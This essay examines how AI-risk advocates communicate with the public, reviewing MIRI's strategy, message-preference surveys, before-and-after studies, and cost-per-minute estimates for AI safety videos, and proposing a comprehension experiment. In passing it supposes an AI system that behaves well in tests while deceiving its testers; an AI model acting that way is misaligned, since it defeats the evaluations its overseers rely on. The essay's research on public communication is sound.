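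MIRI made communicating with the public a priority only in 2024. By then, according to MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), it had become more pessimistic that anyone would solve alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful that governments would agree to halt the development of the most advanced AI. In May it published a plan for persuading major powers to do so, *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*. Several people had advised its communications manager to be more diplomatic. She refused, partly because staff at many other organisations agreed with MIRI in private but gave the public a "watered-down version". She also expected ordinary political bargaining to weaken any law until it was useless. MIRI therefore feared dilution much as Vaughan did, and it responded by being blunter.

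MIRI planned to combine short messages with longer explanations. It distinguished "wave" content, such as talk shows and social media posts, from "rock" content, such as books and websites that stay useful for years. Someone might hear about AI risk on a talk show, look up MIRI's book, and then follow its posts. MIRI also planned a detailed online reference to cover complexities the book would have to leave out. A talk show would score badly on Vaughan's components, but in this plan it only has to make people curious. The plan depends on how many of them go on to the book, and MIRI admitted that it found it hard to measure how effective its channels were.

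MIRI also asked much more of politicians than of voters. It thought politicians would pass strong enough laws only if they understood that misaligned AI would kill everyone, including their own children. It mainly wanted the public to call for regulation, since elected politicians like to please their voters.

Saying nothing is also a weaker option for AI risk than it was for EA. EA could stay out of the newspapers and remain unknown to nearly everyone, but most people already have opinions about AI. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026) cites an NBC News poll in which American voters' net opinion of AI was worse than their opinion of ICE, the immigration enforcement agency. A pro-industry network of political funds has reported raising more than $75 million. If people who worry about extinction say nothing, voters will hear about AI from the industry and from politicians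 with other concerns.

The number of supporters matters too. In March 2026, a protest against the AI race in San Francisco drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First told Transformer that Congress will act on AI one way or another, and that whichever organised groups turn up will shape the law. On this view, a thousand experts who understood alignment perfectly could lose to a well-funded lobby because few voters supported them.

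Blunt statements can also backfire. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, parted with its head of public engagement, John Sherman, a little over two weeks after hiring him. Clips had surfaced in which he told podcast listeners that the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn down the labs. Sherman said he regretted the wording, and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut AI development down once it learned of the risk. Podcasts do well on Vaughan's components of fidelity, but anyone can take a sentence from one out of context. The full episode might not have done much to change how people took Sherman's remark.

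In April 2026 police arrested a twenty-year-old man for allegedly throwing a petrol bomb at the home of OpenAI's chief executive. He had reportedly written essays about existential risk and posted 34 messages on an activist group's server over a couple of years. Transformer's article argues that a broad political movement would give such anger a peaceful outlet, as the climate movement has. A single alleged attack is weak evidence for or against this. But the man had apparently spent a long time on the subject, so short messages don't obviously explain the alleged attack.

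### Talking about jobs and children instead

Transformer's article recommends that AI safety groups campaign on the worries people already have, such as jobs, surveillance, children and data centres. Sherman calls these "side roads" to the same destination. Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, rejects the idea of a popular movement. He expects it to drop existential risk from its agenda while trying to satisfy everyone, and notes that causes that rally a crowd, such as a ban on new data centres, don't necessarily make good policy. He thinks AI safety's best assets are its experts' credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run movement could ruin both. Leicht admitted that insiders understand AI very differently from everyone else and that he had no solution.

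*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested which worries about AI people find most compelling. Working with the Seismic Foundation, the researchers surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. They used 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In each of 15 rounds, respondents saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs ranked first and those about children also did well, while those about existential risk ranked last.

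This test measured which messages people preferred, not how concerned they were, which laws they supported or whether they understood the messages. The scores are also relative, so one theme has to come last even if all 18 messages would persuade people to sign a petition. In focus groups, people who cared deeply about their jobs rarely connected them with politics, and often thought it was their own responsibility to retrain. The most popular message may therefore not be the one that gets people to write to their representatives.

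Trippenbach and colleagues suspect that reminders of death make people defensive, and that this might weaken messages such as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies". Their test can't distinguish this explanation from others, such as dull wording. They found that one odd sentence about an AI therapist had lowered the average for mental health. Existential risk also had only three messages, so a single weak one could have lowered its average too.

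Their paper also gives a small example of lost nuance. Its abstract calls existential risk the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics", but the results section puts it last or second-last for most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. Transformer's article, citing a 2025 Seismic poll, reports that existential risk comes last among the public's concerns about AI in every demographic, though both the article and the abstract had room to mention the exception.

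Changing the subject is different from distorting a message. A mother who supports an age limit on chatbots may understand that law perfectly and know nothing about losing control of AI. If Sherman is right, she will listen to the larger argument later because she already distrusts the companies, but if Leicht is right, she will stop being involved once the age limit passes. Researchers could find out by following such supporters over time, but the message test measured only what people found compelling on one day.

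### Three minutes of reading and an hour at Harvard

In *Effective AI Outreach*, Noah Wilson tested four short messages about AI catastrophe. He gave 100 Americans one message each and asked how it had changed their views. Twenty were his friends and family, and he recruited the other 80 online. The whole survey took three minutes on average. Afterwards, 79% said they were more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI, and about 80% said they were more supportive of federal regulation.

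Wilson had no control group and didn't ask about people's views beforehand. Each question offered three ways to report an increase and only one to report a decrease. People who have just read a warning can also guess which answer the researcher hopes for. He measured self-reported concern and support for policy, but not what people had understood.

The differences between his texts are worth a look, though they could easily be due to chance.

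| Text | Average time | Change in concern (−1 to 3) | Change in support for regulation (−1 to 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts are worried | 1:37 | 1.52 | 1.56 |
| Why AI may take its goals literally and seek power | 3:05 | 1.24 | 1.60 |
| An analogy for superintelligence | 3:11 | 1.36 | 1.60 |
| A story about gradually losing control | 4:11 | 1.88 | 2.04 |

The text that explained why an AI might become dangerous raised concern the least, slightly less than one that mainly reported experts' worries. If a larger study confirmed this, a campaigner who chose texts by how much they raised concern would reject the explanation. Judging messages this way could therefore favor the text that teaches readers the least.

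The Existential Risk Observatory, which warns the public about threats to humanity mainly through traditional media, asked people the same questions before and after they saw a news item. Its *Paper Summary* describes the first study, which had 500 American and Dutch participants, 50 for each of ten surveys. On average, 40% ranked AI higher among possible causes of human extinction afterwards, or named it for the first time. The average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%.

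A follow-up in April 2023, *AI X-risk in the News*, tested seven items on 350 Americans. Concern rose by 1.5 points on a scale of 0 to 10 after an article in *The Economist* and a CNN interview, and by 0.7 after a Fox News video. When the Observatory combined the two studies, longer articles tended to do better, as Vaughan would expect. But there were few articles, and the comparison only measured how many readers moved AI up their list.

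The first study also contains the best available evidence on racing. Although participants became more aware of the risk, the share who endorsed military involvement in AI development didn't rise. This is reassuring about the general public, but it's weak evidence about the defence officials and investors Karnofsky had in mind, who are unlikely to be among the 500 people in a survey. Support for military involvement is also an imperfect measure of support for racing, since people can want to beat a rival country without wanting the army to do it.

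Neither study tested how long the changes lasted. In a comment under a later forum post, the Observatory's founder put the average "persistent" conversion rate at 22% and estimated that the Observatory's work had changed the minds of about 1.8 million people. He added that the audience figures used in this estimate, mostly newspaper circulations, might be too high. Survey participants are also paid to read to the end, which newspaper subscribers may not do.

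Vaughan would expect more from a live event with time for questions. In March 2026 Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard, followed by about 35 minutes of discussion with a moderator who raised objections and 13 minutes of audience questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of 89 people who completed surveys both before and after the event. Their average estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment, if AI development went largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them.

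An hour at Harvard moved the average estimate by 6.4 points, and a single news item moved the Observatory's by 6.8. These similar shifts don't show that the two work equally well, because the Harvard audience had chosen to attend and started with much higher estimates, and the questions differed. More importantly, the aim of an accurate explanation isn't to produce a large shift. Someone who understands both the argument and the best objection to it may reasonably end up less worried, as perhaps the two experts did.

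The newcomers at Harvard also became more confident in their estimates, by 0.8 on a five-point scale. Kestin and Soares take the general rise in confidence as a sign of greater clarity. They may be right, but people can feel sure of something they have misunderstood, and nobody asked the participants to explain what they had heard. Soares, who gave the talk, had an interest in its success.

| Study | Concern or perceived risk | Support for policy | Understanding |
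|---|---|---|---|
| Trippenbach and colleagues | No, only which messages people preferred | No | No |
| Wilson | Yes | Yes | No |
| Existential Risk Observatory | Yes | Yes, including a moratorium on AI in the follow-up | No |
| Kestin and Soares | Yes | Only whether AI risk should be a global priority | No |

Only the last column would test fidelity. The Observatory asked some open-ended questions in its first study, but its main indicators don't depend on whether people gave the right reasons. Someone who expects robots to hate us and someone who expects a well-behaved system to be deceiving its testers can both put the risk at 20%. *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* compared frightening, hopeful and mixed versions of an article, and likewise asked readers about their emotions and how large they thought the risk was.

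### The price of a good minute

Donors who fund videos have to compare them somehow. In September 2025 Austin Chen and Marcus Abramovitch (2025), in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, tried to do for AI videos what GiveWell does for charities. Chen works at Manifund, a funding platform that had supported some of these videos. Their measure is:

quality-adjusted viewer minutes = views × length × share watched × *Qa* × *Qf* × *Qm*

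*Qa* is the value of the audience, where 1 is the value of a person chosen at random from the world. *Qf* is the fidelity of the message. *Qm* is how closely the message matches what the rater wants to say, from −1 to 1. Dividing the total by the cost gives each channel's quality-adjusted minutes per dollar, and they found that good channels produced about 150 to 300.

This *Qf* combines how well the audience receives the message with how important the message is, so it differs somewhat from Vaughan's fidelity. The rater sets it by choosing how many minutes of a video he would trade for one minute by Robert Miles, a well-known maker of videos on AI safety. Viewers aren't asked any questions. A commenter who makes interactive films objected that YouTube provides no data on what viewers learned, so the method could measure only the cost of attention.

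Michaël Trazzi's TikTok account shows how much the weights matter. It had 4.15 million minutes of viewing, mostly from clips of other people's interviews, and Abramovitch put the cost at $26,000, including unpaid time. That is about 160 minutes per dollar before any adjustment, five times the figure for Miles's channel (31.6 million minutes for an estimated $1 million). Abramovitch gave the TikTok clips a fidelity of 0.1 and an overall quality of 0.1, which implies a *Qm* of about 0.5, but Trazzi disagreed.

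| Weights for the TikTok account | *Qa* | *Qf* | *Qm* | Adjusted minutes per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abramovitch's | 2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 16 |
| Abramovitch's, with Trazzi's fidelity | 2 | 0.45 | 0.5 | 72 |
| Trazzi's | 3 | 0.45 | 0.75 | 162 |
| Trazzi's first attempt | 3 | 0.9 | 0.75 | 324 |

Depending on the weights, the same clips are either a waste of money or as good as the best channels. Fidelity matters more than the other two weights together. Trazzi's fidelity figure multiplies Abramovitch's result by 4.5, while his other two weights multiply it by only 2.25. But with Abramovitch's other two weights, the account would need a fidelity of about 0.94 to reach 150 minutes per dollar, so fidelity alone doesn't decide the result. Trazzi halved his fidelity figure from 0.9 to 0.45 after another commenter found it implausible and he had compared it with the weights for other channels,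 although nobody had learned anything new about his viewers.

Miles's channel comes out at 379 because Abramovitch gave it an audience weight of 12, compared with 2 for TikTok. Abramovitch had asked about 50 people which AI safety YouTubers they watched or liked, and everyone named Miles first. He met about 46 of them at a San Francisco venue and a regular social event. Their answers are decent evidence that Miles influenced people in those circles, but weak evidence about his average viewer.

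The less subjective numbers were also unreliable. Chen and Abramovitch initially credited Trazzi's TikTok account with about a tenth of its real viewing time. Miles reported 46.4 million minutes on his own channel and cited an AI search tool's figure of only about $300,000 for the grants he had received. Those figures would give his channel a score of about 1,860. Chen replied that the $1 million included the value of Miles's unpaid time.

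The order also changes when the channels are ranked by views per dollar. A commenter on the forum version of the post did this, and Trazzi's TikTok came first with 217, while Miles's channel came seventh with 7. The commenter thought the first minute someone watches matters far more than the hundredth. Abramovitch answered that hardly anyone takes action because of a one-minute video. Trazzi pointed to a video by a small channel, Siliconversations, that urged viewers to email their representatives about AI and led to some 2,000 emails from about 80,000 views. That is a good result for a campaign, but the number of emails doesn't show what the senders thought they were asking for.

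Chen and Abramovitch were open about this. They published their spreadsheet so that other people could use their own weights, and they didn't want anyone to redirect large sums because of it. The method is useful for comparing costs, but its fidelity weight is somebody's opinion of a video, expressed as a number. Vaughan's components described roughly the same kind of opinion without numbers.

### What EA-linked organisations now pay for

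Some of the money for these videos comes from the organisations that had worried about mass media. 80,000 Hours spent about $126,000 on one video for its channel AI in Context, including $75,200 for staff time. Rational Animations, which makes animated explainers, told Abramovitch that it had received and spent $4.4 million. He found $2.785 million in grants to it from Open Philanthropy. Miles's grants came from the Long-Term Future Fund, another EA-linked funder.

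A member of the AI in Context team defended its approach in the comments. She wrote that a video's value depends partly on whether viewers come away with a memorable overall sense of what it was about. That may require a good story, and some stories take 20 minutes to tell while others take 45. Vaughan made a similar argument about podcasts. The team was not yet targeting a particular audience because it first wanted to find out whether it could make good videos. She also warned that one big success was a poor predictor of how the next video would do.

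Mox, the venue where Abramovitch had questioned people, defended its plans by arguing that video buys attention cheaply. Mox's *A fellowship for AI safety video creators* announced a paid, full-time, three-month programme for twenty people, who would make anything from long videos to TikToks. It estimated that a dollar buys about 120 viewer minutes and called this "attention arbitrage". That is far more than the ten minutes of viewing that, by Abramovitch's comparison, a dollar would buy if viewers were paid the world's average income. But the estimate counts every minute of video equally, so it doesn't address the objection that watching the videos does harm.

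The Frame Fellowship, an eight-week programme for people who make videos about AI safety, has a different justification. Its co-founder, Akshyae Singh, told Transformer that the catastrophic risks aren't hard to grasp and that he can explain them to his parents. He thinks experts make them unintelligible by treating communication with ordinary people as a nuisance. Singh may well be right about his parents, but unlike TikTok viewers, they can interrupt him.

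### Asking people to explain it back

A better experiment would ask people to restate the argument. Researchers could randomly assign adults to a one-minute clip, a 1,000-word article, a 20-minute conversation with someone who knows the subject, or an unrelated video. The first three would all cover the same five points:

1. Companies are trying to build AI systems more capable than people.
2. Nobody yet knows how to make such systems reliably pursue the goals their makers intend.
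3. A system could behave well in tests and still be dangerous.
4. The danger extends to whoever builds it, so winning a race would not make the winner safe.
5. Companies should therefore have to show that a powerful system is safe before they release it.

Afterwards, participants would explain the argument aloud, as if to a friend, before seeing any questions that might give the answers away. They would then choose one policy from a list that included mandatory safety tests, an international halt, leaving decisions to the companies, and spending heavily to beat a rival country. Markers who didn't know which format each participant had seen would score each point in the explanation as correct, missing or wrong. A month later, participants would repeat both tasks without seeing the material again.

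The option of beating a rival directly tests Karnofsky's worry. If 20% of the control group chose it and 30% of those who saw the clip did, the clip would have done harm however much it raised concern. The researchers would need about 290 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large. If 30% dropped out before the second test, they would need to start with roughly 420 per group and hold 140 hours of conversation. Detecting a five-point difference would take almost four times as many people.

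A conversation might do better than the clip simply because it lasts twenty times as long, so the study should include another group that watches 20 minutes of video. A further group should come across the clip in an ordinary feed, where they can scroll past it, because paying people to watch hides how many would stop early. Only 15.5% of viewers watched Trazzi's most popular clip to the end. Since retelling tends to remove qualifications, the researchers could also play the recorded explanations to new listeners and test those listeners too. Government officials would be harder to recruit, but a smaller sample of them would be worthwhile because a misunderstanding among them could matter more.

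Campaigners and recruiters could draw different conclusions from the same result. Suppose people who saw the clip could restate only two of the five points after a month, but chose safety tests as often as people who had a conversation. The clip would then be good enough for a campaign for a safety-testing law, but useless for finding researchers. If the article did as well as the conversation on every measure, there would be little reason to pay for conversations with beginners. If all the groups did no better than the control group after a month, a single exposure would have little lasting effect in any format, and campaigners would need to study repeated exposure.

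Comparing clips with conversations also requires accounting for how many people each reaches. Suppose a conversation costs $20 and half the participants can still give the argument a month later, so each success costs $40. At 217 views per dollar, $40 buys about 8,700 views on TikTok, so the clip would be cheaper per success if more than one viewer in 8,700 remembered the argument. But if one in 8,700 remembered it and another drew the opposite conclusion, the clip would cause one harmful misunderstanding for every success. An experiment with 420 people per group could detect large effects, which would be enough to replace a guess of 0.1 or 0.45 with a measurement, but it couldn't detect effects this rare.

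The experiment needn't be expensive. At $50 an hour, 140 hours of conversation would cost $7,000. Even if recruiting participants and marking their answers cost several times as much, the total would be well below what 80,000 Hours spent on one video.
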